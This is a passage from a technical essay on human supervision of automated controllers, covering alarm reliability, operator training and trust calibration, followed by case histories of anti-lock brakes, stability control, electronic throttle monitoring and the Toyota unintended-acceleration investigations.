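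Counting how often operators intervene when nothing has failed is also useful. An operator who stops the machine at every flicker of a gauge would get a perfect score on a test that counts only caught failures, and the employer would discover the unnecessary stops only in normal production. In the scratch inspection experiment, people whose aid was less reliable to begin with seemed to react to smaller losses of reliability, but they also reported many losses that had not happened.

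## Deciding the operator's role, information and training

Once an employer knows how often its operators catch a failure, it can work out how much they add to safety. The controller in the earlier example fails dangerously once per million hours. Suppose the regulator allows only one uncaught failure per 100 million hours, or $10^{-8}$ per hour. A checker working alone could miss at most one failure in 100, so it would need 99% coverage. If an operator backs up a checker with coverage $C$ and misses a share $m$ of the failures that get past it, the requirement becomes

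$$10^{-6}\,(1-C)\,m \le 10^{-8}, \quad \text{so} \quad C \ge 1-\frac{0.01}{m}.$$

| Share the operator misses | Coverage the checker needs |
| --- | --- |
| 100% (or no operator) | 99% |
| 48% | 97.9% |
| 33% | 97.0% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 1% | none |

An operator who misses 48% of failures, as pilots did with their first unexpected event, lowers the coverage required of the checker from 99% to 97.9%, so it may miss about two failures in 100 instead of one. Engineers could get about the same benefit by halving the checker's misses.

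Even this modest benefit depends on two optimistic assumptions about the operator. The formula assumes that the operator's misses are independent of the checker's, but a false sensor reading that causes the checker to miss a failure probably appears on the operator's display too. If the operator misses 80% of the failures that get past the checker, the checker needs 98.75% coverage. The formula also assumes that operators who notice a failure act in time. If a quarter of those who notice act too late, the miss rate rises from 48% to 61% and the required coverage rises to 98.4%.

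The checker also means the operator sees far fewer failures. With 97.9% coverage, one failure gets past the checker about every 48 million hours, or once a decade across the fleet of 10,000 machines. No experiment has tested how people respond to failures that rare, and 48% may be too optimistic.

Operators can cause accidents as well as prevent them. If every uncaught failure is an accident, operators behind this checker prevent about one accident per 92 million hours. If they intervene needlessly once per 1,000 hours, and one in 50,000 of those interventions causes an accident, they cause almost two accidents for each one they prevent.

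Experiments on decision aids have found that people can make a good system's results worse. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people judged whether two photographs showed the same face, with help from a system that was right 95% of the time. Their final answers were less accurate than the system's own, even among those who trusted it. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* found that people with an automated aid were much less accurate than they would have been if they had combined its judgements with their own in the ideal way. The people in these experiments had to decide every case, whereas the operator of a reliable controller can usually leave it alone. Needless overrides may therefore do less harm with such a controller, but an employer still needs to measure that harm.

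### Four possible roles

Having an operator watch the controller continuously makes most sense when there is no checker, failures are visible, and there is time to respond. In the example, operators who caught 52% of failures would prevent 2.6 a year across the fleet if there were no checker. With a checker that has 97.9% coverage, the same 5 million hours of watching each year would prevent about one failure every 18 years. Few people could stay alert for failures that rare, and their attention would probably do more good elsewhere.

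An operator who only responds to alarms can do other work in the meantime. Leaving the monitoring to instruments avoids lapses caused by boredom, and the operator can still diagnose unfamiliar problems, which a person may do better than software. But some failures set off no alarm, and an operator called away from another task needs time to understand the situation. The role therefore works much better when a tank will overflow in ten minutes than when a vehicle will leave the road in two seconds.

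Operators can also act as planners, who decide when and where to use the controller. If all of the example controller's failures happen in frost, keeping the machine off for nine in ten frosty hours would prevent about nine in ten failures. That is more than the 52% prevented by watching, and nobody has to notice a failure or react quickly. The planner needs only a thermometer and a rule. However, someone must first have found the frost pattern in the fleet's reports, and the rule won't prevent failures whose conditions nobody has identified.

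The remaining choice is to give the operator no safety role, as with the engine controllers described earlier. This is right for failures that happen too fast for a person to respond or that a person cannot see. It forces the designer to provide all of the 99% coverage automatically, and it keeps a nominal supervisor from being blamed for a failure they could not have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes such blame a *moral crumple zone*.

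One operator may have different roles for different failures. The driver of a warehouse cart, for example, could plan its routes and respond to a low-battery alarm but have no part in emergency braking. An assessor should therefore ask, for each failure on the list, whether the operator can detect it, how long they have to respond, and what they could do about it. If any answer is unsatisfactory, the operator provides no protection against that failure, even if their job description makes them responsible for it.

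Designers sometimes leave part of the task to the operator to keep them involved. This may preserve manual skill, but it doesn't ensure careful checking. In the comparison by Manzey and colleagues, people checked too little with all three aids, not just with the most automated one.

### Alarms that are almost always false

Suppose a detector catches every dangerous failure of the example controller but also gives one false alarm per 1,000 hours. In a million hours, it gives 1,000 false alarms and one true one. With failure rate $\lambda$, false alarm rate $f$, and a share $d$ of failures that set off the alarm, the share of alarms that are true is

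$$\frac{d\lambda}{d\lambda + f}.$$

| One false alarm per | Share of alarms that are true |
| --- | --- |
| 100 hours | 0.01% |
| 1,000 hours | 0.1% |
| 10,000 hours | 1% |
| 100,000 hours | 9% |
| 1 million hours | 50% |

At one false alarm per 1,000 hours, an operator hears one every two years, or about 15 in a career. Nearly all operators would hear only false alarms before they retired. They might well start to reset the alarm without looking, which is a form of disuse. In 1995 James Bliss and two colleagues found that most people in an experiment matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering about half of them when half were true. Operators who did this with the example alarm would ignore it almost every time.

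Operators should still answer every alarm. If each alarm means stopping the machine for five minutes to check, the fleet loses about 83 hours of work for each real failure it catches. That is a small loss compared with a failure that could kill someone. The employer can see this from the fleet's figures, but an individual operator can't see it from experience, because every alarm they have stopped for was false.

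Telling people how many false alarms to expect may not be enough to improve their performance. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, participants looked for mines in images with the help of an automated aid. Those who knew how many false alarms to expect were not significantly better at finding mines than those who didn't.

Reducing false alarms is more promising. Raising the detector's threshold does this but may make it miss real failures. Designers can instead require two detectors to agree. Suppose each gives one minute-long false alarm per 1,000 hours and catches 95% of failures. If the detectors are independent, their false alarms will coincide only about once in 30 million hours. Together they will still catch 90% of failures, and 96% of the alarms will be true. As with redundant channels, though, the result depends mainly on shared causes. If one false alarm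 in 100 has a cause that affects both detectors, joint false alarms will come once per 100,000 hours, and only 8% of alarms will be true.

A display that shows the temperature next to the alarm would also help operators see which alarms are most urgent. In frost, the example controller fails once per 10,000 hours, so about 9% of the alarms in frost are true even with a single detector. Suppressing the alarm in warm weather would be risky, though, because the frost pattern may not explain every future failure.

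### Showing the controller's confidence

A controller that can estimate its own reliability from moment to moment can show the operator that estimate before anything goes wrong. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested such a display with 30 flight instructors in a moving simulator. Each flew 28 approaches with an aid that used a neural network to detect ice on the aircraft and help the pilot deal with it. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw a continually updated indication of its confidence.

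The pilots with live information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response didn't work. This is some of the best evidence for any of the remedies, because the participants were professionals and the measured benefit was in flying as well as in trust.

However, the display has to convey something the operator can use. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* found that people did about equally well whether the aid gave a graded judgement or a plain yes or no. A pilot can also feel how the aircraft responds and combine that evidence with the aid's confidence, which may partly explain the better result in the icing study.

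The confidence estimate must also be reliable. A controller that has misread a sensor may show high confidence and make its failure harder to notice. In the example, designers who knew about frost could lower the displayed confidence as the temperature drops. But if the cause were a coincidence of timing that nobody had discovered, the display would show the usual high confidence during the failure. Before relying on such a display, an employer should check how often recorded failures occurred while confidence was high.

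### Meeting failures in training

Many operators learn only from a manual that their controller can fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared such a warning with direct experience of failure. Twenty-four engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life support with an aid that raised an alarm for faults and diagnosed them. The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to check it. For half the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the researchers made sure these students knew about the misses.

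In the main session, the aid worked correctly for the first nine faults, missed the 10th and 13th, and misdiagnosed the 14th.

| Error in the main session | Warning only | Warning and experience of misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did not notice the first missed fault in time | 80% | 18% |
| Did not notice the second missed fault in time | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

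Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but the difference at the first missed fault is too large to attribute to chance. The difference disappeared at the second missed fault, probably because the other students had learned the same lesson from the first. Training therefore taught people in advance what they would otherwise have learned from a real failure, which is what an employer wants if the first failure could be fatal.

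The training did not make people less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. The pattern was reversed in an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe. People who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but paid no more attention when the alarm was silent. So an employer should include each important kind of failure in training. A pilot who has practised with a dead display may be no better prepared for one that shows a plausible but false altitude.

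Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that even one failure could have a lasting effect. In their experiment with 88 students, the aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the main session. At the end, 4.5% of these students followed another wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of the others. Among those who worked for two hours, the students who had the early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to check a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the rest, and the gap did not close over that time.

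More checking would not have prevented all the errors. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, five had looked at every reading they needed, and four of those five seem not to have taken in what they saw. Instructors should therefore ask trainees what the readings mean instead of just recording whether they looked at them.

According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training cannot prevent people from following automation when it is wrong. The two experiments don't really contradict this, because training reduced some errors without eliminating them. Participants also took the tests within hours of the failure in training. For a controller that fails once per million hours, an employer needs to know whether the training's effect lasts for months. It could find out by testing different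 groups of operators at different intervals after training.

### Planted tests and manual practice

Airport security keeps reminding screeners of rare threats. Software occasionally inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. Airports do this because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did.

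Two years later, Wolfe and his colleagues interrupted a search for rare targets with short periods in which targets were common and people got feedback on their answers. This helped people continue to miss fewer of the rare targets. The researchers concluded that rarity had mainly made people less willing to report a target, rather than less able to see it. Planted items probably work by making people more willing to report targets again, so an employer should expect more false alarms and fewer misses.

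The example fleet could use the same method by showing each operator a false gauge reading ten times a year while the machine runs normally. With 10,000 operators, this would provide 100,000 tests a year, enough to measure the overall miss rate to within half a percentage point. A firm with 20 operators would get 200 tests, whereas a simulator allows only one unannounced test per person, or 20 in total. But these results would describe operators who expect tests, so they would apply only while the tests continued.

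Planted failures are suitable only if the operator's response is harmless. Stopping a factory press for a test delays work by a few minutes, but a pilot who shuts down a healthy engine because of a false reading creates an emergency. The software that inserts the readings also becomes part of the safety system, because it could hide a genuine failure. If the false readings are recognisable, operators will learn to detect the tests but still miss genuine failures.

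Periods of manual work can also keep people involved. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues had participants take over a gauge-watching task from the automation for ten minutes in the middle of a session. Afterwards, these participants caught more of the automation's failures than people who had not taken over. The US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable, although its main concern was flying skill.

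However, manual practice on the real machine can add considerable risk. Suppose operators working by hand cause one dangerous event per 100,000 hours. If they worked by hand 1% of the time, they would add $0.01 \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-7}$ events per hour, ten times the whole allowance of $10^{-8}$. Practice should therefore take place in a simulator, or in conditions where a mistake does little harm.

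### Stated limitations and calibrated trust

A written statement of a system's weaknesses costs much less than training. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* tested such a statement on 418 people in the UK who rated an AI system's predictions about skin lesions. Some first saw a statement that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction. The statement affected only their ratings of individual predictions, and the effect was small and inconsistent. Their trust also did not become more accurate over the 15 cases.

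The study compared people's trust with the system's accuracy on the cases they saw. Each participant received one of five sets of cases. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how closely trust matched accuracy, while the information given beforehand explained about 3%. The researchers infer that the cases influenced people more than the introduction did, but the measure itself may account for part of the difference. If everyone had rated their trust at 70 out of 100, they would have looked well calibrated on a set where the system was 70% accurate and badly calibrated on one where it was 50% accurate. The participants also never learned which predictions were correct, so it isn't surprising that they did not improve. A list of limitations alone is unlikely to help operators much, but a short rule such as "do not run below zero degrees" might do better because it tells them what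 to do.

Even a remedy that calibrates trust may not help people catch failures. Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, studied people using an automated aid whose reliability varied between 80% and 95% over several blocks of a task. How closely a person's trust followed these changes was only weakly related to how well they performed or how many of the aid's failures they detected. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* cites this study as a warning that trust may not predict the ability to notice failures.

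This is to be expected, because someone who knows that an aid is wrong 5% of the time still doesn't know which of its answers are wrong. To find out, they need a good display, time to look, and enough skill to recognise a wrong answer. The study may also have been a weak test, because the aid's reliability changed in steps of only five percentage points. According to *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, people are more sensitive to moderate or large differences in reliability.

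Calibrated trust matters more for a planner, who has to decide whether to use the controller in today's conditions. For a monitor, the employer should measure how many failures the operator catches, even if training them to catch more distorts their trust. For example, planting ten failures a year produces one every 50 hours, which is 20,000 times the real rate. Operators who came to expect failures that often would be badly calibrated by Lee and See's definition, but they would probably be better at catching a real one.

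### How trust moves after a failure

A single failure can change people's trust much more than a single success. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) had 75 people choose which of two pictures they had seen before. They answered once, received a suggestion from an aid, gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. After each of 40 trials, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. On average, a correct suggestion raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0.

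Trust also fell more when participants lost the trial. Among people whose first answer was right, a wrong suggestion lowered trust in the aid by 5.0 points if they followed it and lost, but by 3.7 if they kept their own answer and won. Yang and colleagues call this *outcome bias*, because the aid was equally wrong both times. However, the outcome may not explain the whole difference, since participants chose whether to follow the suggestion and may have been less sure of their own answer when they did. A similar bias would be a problem in a workplace, because operators may see less reason to report a failure that hurts nobody, even though it is just as much evidence about the failure rate as one that kills someone.

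*Understanding Is Key* notes that overloaded operators are more likely to stop using a system when its wrong decision creates further problems for them. Operators might also stop using a controller after a rare failure. If they are more dangerous than the controller, operating manually could then do more harm than the failure did.

How long the loss of trust lasts seems to depend on the situation. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, trust recovered slowly after an early wrong diagnosis and never reached the level of the group without one. A second failure had a smaller effect. In two driving-simulator experiments, an automated car malfunctioned, signalled, slowed down and stopped at the roadside. Trust fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale but was back to roughly its earlier level by the next rating.

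Some of the drivers in the second experiment had learned beforehand that glare could confuse the car's sensors and how the car would respond. Their trust fell by less than a tenth of a point after the malfunction, and the information had not made them significantly less trusting at the start. Unlike the uninformed drivers, they had also experienced a malfunction during practice, so the information may be only part of the reason their trust held up. The groups also had just 11 or 12 people each. But advance notice takes little effort, and it may prevent the kind of shock that leads people to abandon a controller that is still safer than they are.

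### What one failure should change

A reasonable response to a failure depends on the fleet record and the cause. Suppose the example fleet has had 20 dangerous failures in 20 million hours, and an operator then sees the 21st. The estimated rate rises from 1 to 1.05 per million hours, which is no reason to trust the controller design any less. If the fleet had a long record with no failures, the first failure would matter more, because it would show that a dangerous fault exists.

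The operator's own machine is a different matter. Suppose that one machine in 10,000 has a loose connector that makes it fail once per 1,000 hours, and that the others fail about 0.9 times per million hours, so the fleet average is still one per million. Before any failure, the operator has only a one in 10,000 chance of having the bad machine. After a failure, the chance is

$$\frac{10^{-4}\times 10^{-3}}{10^{-4}\times 10^{-3} + 0.9\times 10^{-6}} = 10\%.$$

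The expected failure rate of this particular machine is now about one per 10,000 hours, a hundred times the average. An operator can sensibly refuse to use it until someone has inspected it, but refusing to use any machine of that type is probably an overreaction.

Once engineers find the cause, they can say how far the lesson extends.

| Cause | What should change |
| --- | --- |
| A random memory error that did no lasting damage | Little, if the record already includes such errors |
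| A loose connector | Nobody uses this machine until it is repaired; others get an inspection |
| A fault that appears only in frost | All operators avoid frost or watch closely in it, and trust the controller as before elsewhere |
| A fault in the latest software | The whole fleet returns to the previous version, if that is safe |
| Unknown | This machine stays out of use where possible, and engineers look for similar reports |

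Explaining the cause of a failure to operators may also help them learn when to trust the system less. In *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014), 225 people searched X-ray images of luggage for weapons with an aid whose reliability varied. Those who expected automation to be trustworthy adjusted their trust more when the reliability rose or fell. This difference disappeared when the researchers changed what people believed had caused the aid's errors. The researchers concluded that blaming errors on something outside the automation helps people understand the situations in which it is less reliable. For the frost-prone controller, that would mean telling operators that the cold caused the failure. The explanation has to be true, because a manufacturer that blamed the weather for a software fault would keep its customers' trust while leaving them in danger.

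The other 9,999 operators need the explanation as much as the one who saw the failure. Their own experience hasn't changed, so without a report they will keep using their machines in frost. The operator who saw it may avoid the controller even on warm days.

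## How throttle, brake and stability control came to be trusted

Software in cars controls how far the throttle opens, when to ease off a brake and which wheel to slow in a skid. Drivers rarely learn how this software can fail, and they don't receive the fleet's failure reports. Manufacturers gave them no part in monitoring these functions, and most drivers don't know when the functions are active. The trust took decades to build, and the first large attempt, with American trucks, went badly.

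### Anti-lock brakes on American trucks

An anti-lock system measures the speed of each wheel. When a wheel slows so fast that it is about to lock, the system briefly releases the brake and then reapplies it, because a sliding tyre cannot steer.

In 1970 US regulators proposed that trucks with air brakes should stop from 60 miles per hour within 217 feet, an average deceleration of 0.55 g, without locking any wheel for more than a moment. As Circuit Judge Ely (1978) recounts in *Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) then relaxed the limit in steps to 293 feet, which requires only 0.41 g. The agency did not formally require anti-lock devices, but manufacturers saw no other practical way to comply.

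The government expected the technology to work. In a December 1974 memo filed with the Department of Transportation's *Truck and Trailer Brake Standards* (1974), a White House adviser recommended letting the rule go ahead because it would save lives and pay for itself in the long run. The rule took effect for trucks in March 1975.

Many of the anti-lock devices did not work on the road. Consolidated Freightways, a haulage company, checked some of its trailers and found that 65% of the devices malfunctioned. A later check found 48%, and General Motors found 59% out of action. The samples were small, but the problems were serious. Radio interference could make the brakes fail without warning. Some warning lights stayed dark when the system had failed. Others flashed constantly, so some drivers and fleet managers disconnected them and then had no warning of later failures. Greyhound disconnected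 the anti-lock devices themselves on its new buses.

NHTSA defended the devices by citing millions of axle miles with no highway accidents attributable to them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even 10 million axle miles without an accident would show, with 95% confidence, only that such accidents happen less than once per 3.3 million axle miles. A five-axle truck accumulates that many axle miles in about 670,000 miles of driving, or roughly seven years of long-haul work. Ely also notes that truck users did not always report defects, and that in the summer of 1975 the agency tested just three tractor-trailers built to the rule.

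The mechanical fallback had changed too, because manufacturers had fitted stronger front brakes to meet the shorter stopping distances. If the anti-lock device failed, these brakes could lock the front wheels or pull the truck to one side. The court concluded that the new trucks might be more dangerous than the old ones. It struck down the 60 mph stopping distances and suspended the anti-lock requirement until NHTSA had better evidence from vehicles in use. NHTSA's *FMVSS Interpretation* (1978), a letter to a brake maker, records that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 1978 and that the rest of the standard stayed in force.

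When a lower court suspended the rule for two weeks in January 1976, manufacturers immediately began building trucks without the devices, whose high cost had held down sales, according to Commercial Motor's *Chaos in USA*.

Anti-lock brakes returned more gradually. Mercedes offered an electronic system made by Bosch on its large saloon in 1978, other car makers followed in the 1980s, and NHTSA required anti-lock brakes on new truck tractors again from 1997. This time the devices were reliable enough to keep, but their effect on safety was modest. In a 2010 evaluation, NHTSA estimated that they reduced tractor-trailer crashes by 3% and found no statistically significant reduction in fatal crashes.

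### Better brakes, same number of crashes

Anti-lock brakes did very well on test tracks, and one German analysis predicted that they could prevent 10 to 15% of severe crashes. The prediction assumed that drivers would go on driving as before. But according to *risk homeostasis theory*, people accept a certain level of risk, so when a car becomes safer, they drive less carefully until the risk is back where it was.

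In *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) tested this by randomly assigning Munich taxi drivers to taxis with or without anti-lock brakes. Random assignment matters because cautious people might otherwise be more likely to buy the safer car. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied the drivers' behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

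The two groups had about the same number of accidents, though of different kinds. Gerald Wilde, the psychologist who proposed the theory, later wrote that observers riding as ordinary passengers found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took curves more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately and caused more conflicts with other traffic. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways in which drivers compensated for the better brakes, such as paying less attention because they felt safer.

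The study is good evidence that drivers offset some of the benefit, but it can't show that they offset all of it. Wilde reports 747 accidents in total. If each group had about half of them and drove equally far, the statistical uncertainty in the comparison is roughly 15% either way, so the study could easily have missed a benefit of 5 or 10%. Taxi drivers also drive far more than most people, and may learn sooner what their brakes can do.

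In 2009, using much larger samples than earlier studies, Charles Kahane and Jennifer Dang of NHTSA estimated that anti-lock brakes reduced all crashes by 6% in cars but had almost no net effect on fatal ones. Fatal collisions with pedestrians fell by 13%, while fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road rose by 9%. Nobody has fully explained the increase. Drivers may have taken more risks, or they may have swerved off the road in emergencies because the front wheels no longer locked and the car could still steer.

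### Stability control

Electronic stability control uses much of the same hardware. It compares where the driver is steering with how the car is turning, which it measures with a rotation sensor. If the car turns less than the driver intends, the system brakes an inner rear wheel to help it turn more sharply. If the tail slides out, it brakes the outer front wheel. It can also reduce engine power. Mercedes began selling the system in 1995. The company made it standard on the A-Class, its new small car, after a journalist rolled one in a swerve test in 1997.

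Researchers could not randomly assign cars this time, so they compared kinds of crashes. Imagine two otherwise similar groups of cars. Those without stability control have 200 crashes in which the car runs off the road and 1,000 in which another driver hits it from behind. Those with stability control have 120 and 1,000. The system should make no difference to being hit from behind, so those crashes indicate how much each group drives. The estimated effect is

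$$1 - \frac{120/1000}{200/1000} = 40\%.$$

In 2007 Dang estimated that stability control cut fatal run-off-road crashes by 36% in cars and 70% in light trucks and vans, including sport utility vehicles. Charles Farmer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, estimated in 2006 that it cut all fatal crashes by 43%, but lowered the figure to 33% in 2010. His estimate for fatal single-vehicle crashes fell from 56% to 49%. These declines may have occurred because estimates often shrink as data accumulate, or because early buyers of the system differed from later ones. Alena Erke, a Norwegian researcher who combined the published studies in 2008, found a 49% reduction in single-vehicle crashes but thought the figure was probably somewhat too high, partly because studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished.

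Even a much smaller figure would be impressive. The effects were largest in the crashes that stability control is supposed to prevent, and studies in several countries found effects in the same direction. The United States required stability control on all new light vehicles from September 2011, and the European Union on all new cars from November 2014. Regulators waited for evidence from cars in everyday use before requiring it, the reverse of the order they had followed in 1975.

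It is less certain why drivers didn't cancel this benefit by taking more risks. One plausible reason is that many never feel stability control intervene, so they don't learn to rely on it. A driver with anti-lock brakes, by contrast, feels the shorter or straighter stop and can learn to brake later. If that is right, it helped that people gave stability control no thought, and well-informed trust might even have made it less useful.

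### How an electronic throttle checks itself

The throttle is a flap that controls how much air enters a petrol engine, and so how much power the engine produces. The US safety rule for accelerators dates from when the pedal opened this flap by pulling a cable or rod. According to the Federal Register (2002), the rule relied on two return springs on the linkage, either of which could close the throttle if something broke. In an electronic throttle, sensors measure the pedal's position and software controls a motor that moves the flap. A spring can't correct software that makes the motor hold the flap open. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2012) proposed extending the rule to the ways electronic throttles fail.

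Manufacturers had to work out their own defences long before then. They began with the pedal, which has two position sensors with different outputs. For example, one sensor's voltage might rise from 1 to 4 volts as the pedal goes down, while the other's is always half as high. Readings of 3 and 1.5 volts then mean that the pedal is two-thirds of the way down. Readings of 3 and 0 volts can't both be right, so a wire must have broken. A short circuit between the two outputs makes both readings the same, which reveals a fault here but would look normal if the sensors were identical.

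The software needs its own check. According to *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019), Audi, BMW, Daimler, Porsche and Volkswagen compared their engine controls, found that their monitoring methods were already similar, and agreed on a common design. *EGAS Architecture Concept*, an article by an engineer, describes the three levels of this design, which is known as E-Gas.

- Level 1 runs the engine. It reads the pedal, sets the throttle and carries out the usual tests of sensors and motors.
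- Level 2 monitors level 1. It looks at the inputs and outputs and steps in if they don't fit together.
- Level 3 tests the processor on which the other levels run. A separate chip keeps sending it questions with known answers, and shuts off the throttle motor if the answers are wrong.

Suppose the driver presses the pedal lightly, asking for 60 newton metres of torque, but a programming mistake in level 1 opens the throttle enough to produce 200. Level 2 calculates that this pedal position justifies at most 80, and estimates from the airflow that the engine is producing much more. If the excess lasts longer than a short set time, level 2 cuts the power. Like the checker on the warehouse cart, level 2 doesn't have to work out how to run the engine well, because it only checks whether the torque is too high.

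The design rules are as important as the levels. Monitoring has to be simple and, as far as possible, independent of what the driver does. The car has to test its shut-off circuits in every driving cycle. The system must also stay controllable when a new fault occurs while an earlier one remains unnoticed. Level 2 still can't detect every fault. If both pedal sensors wrongly indicate that the driver is pressing hard, and their readings match, all three levels will allow the car to accelerate.

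A throttle is easier to protect than most controls because it has a safe state. The first response to a fault is usually to reduce power, so that the driver can still reach a garage or at least the hard shoulder. The rules permit stopping the engine only when no other response would keep the car controllable. When the Toyota Camry lost one pedal sensor, it limited the throttle opening to about 18 degrees. A separate function cut the fuel above 2,500 revolutions per minute if either sensor indicated that the driver had released the pedal, however far the throttle was open.

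### Toyota and unintended acceleration

These Camry figures come from an investigation that began after a fatal crash. In August 2009, a Lexus sped out of control near San Diego, killing an off-duty police officer and three members of his family. Investigators concluded that a floor mat from another model had trapped the accelerator. Toyota recalled millions of cars because of floor mats and, from January 2010, millions because of pedals that could stick. Critics also suspected the electronics, so NHTSA asked NASA to look for a fault. NASA published its findings in *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011).

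Drivers reported unintended acceleration about once per 100,000 vehicles a year, or once per 1.4 billion miles. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is one report per 47 million hours of driving. The NASA team bought six cars whose owners had complained. At the reported rate, those cars would have had to run day and night for nearly 900 years to produce one event, so the engineers had to look for the cause in the design.

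They found no fault that explained the reports, but they described two ways the electronics could, in theory, open the throttle wide without recording a fault code.

One requires two electrical faults in the pedal that together imitate a driver pressing it. The engineers found the first fault in a pedal from a customer's car, where a *tin whisker*, a hair-thin crystal that can grow from tin plating, had joined the two sensor outputs with a resistance of 248 ohms. If such a short formed while the car was parked and the driver started the engine with the pedal partly pressed, the car recorded no fault. It then responded jerkily, and a slow push on the pedal could open the throttle fully without triggering the reduced-power mode. Releasing the pedal still closed the throttle. For the car to accelerate by itself, it would have needed a second fault with exactly the right resistance and timing.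 NASA argued that if this were happening to many cars, most would have recorded fault codes before the second fault completed the sequence, and the warranty records showed no such pattern.

The other possibility was a software malfunction in the main processor that opened the throttle while fuel and ignition worked normally and the monitoring detected nothing. The team searched more than 280,000 lines of code using automated tools and models, but found no such malfunction. It concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings, but added that a lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur".

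Others dropped the qualification. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood as announcing that there was "no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas". A Toyota executive told WardsAuto that the system's design and testing ensured that real-world acceleration without a command "cannot occur". According to Claims Journal (2013), however, a National Academy of Sciences panel thought that NHTSA was justified in closing its investigation but that nobody could exclude an electronic or software cause.

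### The software evidence in Bookout

In September 2007, a 2005 Camry crashed in Eufaula, Oklahoma, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. In October 2013, a jury decided that electronic defects had caused the car to accelerate, awarded $3 million and found that Toyota had acted in "reckless disregard" of others (Los Angeles Times, *Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in sudden acceleration death case*, 2013). Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. It had won three earlier jury trials, but none involved the alleged software defect (Los Angeles Times, *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict*, 2013).

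The main technical witness was Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs. By his own account, published in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), he led seven engineers who examined the source code in a secure room from January 2012 and wrote a report of more than 800 pages. They had more time with the code than NASA's engineers, who also had to test the hardware.

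Barr's theory was that the throttle could stay where it was if one of the engine computer's programs stopped running. The Camry's software consisted of 24 *tasks*, small programs that take turns on the processor. The operating system keeps a list of which tasks should run, and Barr showed that flipping a single bit in this list could stop one of them while the rest carried on. The most important task, which the court called Task X to keep its name secret, controlled the throttle and cruise control, among much else. In a test with a deliberately stopped task, a car ran for about 30 seconds with the throttle stuck and reached more than 90 miles per hour.

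Several defences should have caught this. But in Barr's account, one routine continued to reset the watchdog timer even after Task X stopped. Many of the other safety checks were inside Task X and stopped with it. One remaining check, on the second processor, depended on the driver's use of the brake. The NASA report lists error-correcting memory among the protections, but Barr testified that the 2005 Camry's main processor did not have it.

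Philip Koopman, a specialist in safety-critical software who also testified for the plaintiffs, criticised how Toyota had written the program. It had more than 10,000 *global variables*, pieces of data that any part of the program can change, and having so many makes it very hard to trace how one part affects another. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy critical of Toyota, reports that the two experts also found no peer review of the code and that Toyota had not checked the source code a supplier had written for the second processor.

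This evidence shows that the 2005 Camry's software was weaker than it should have been and that one hardware error could have defeated its protections, but not that this happened to Bookout. Barr concluded that the death of Task X was more likely than not the cause, but the car kept no record of what its software was doing. A civil jury can reasonably decide on the balance of probabilities, but an assessor can learn little about the failure rate from its verdict, because no one knows how often a bit flips in the wrong place on a Camry.

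### The wrong pedal

Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. Drivers do make this mistake, and a 1989 government study attributed most of an earlier series of complaints, which centred on the Audi 5000, to it. A driver who means to brake and feels the car surge will press harder, and may honestly report afterwards that the car accelerated and the brakes failed. This would fit many of the complaints to NHTSA, in which drivers described a wide-open throttle and useless brakes but nobody found a fault in either. When NHTSA read the crash recorders of 58 Toyotas in 2010, most showed no braking or only late braking.

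The explanation fits the Bookout crash less well. Beasley Allen, the law firm that represented Bookout, says that she used the ordinary brakes first and then the parking brake, which locked a rear tyre and left a skid mark 150 feet long. A driver who applies the parking brake is clearly trying to stop, though she could still have had a foot on the wrong pedal.

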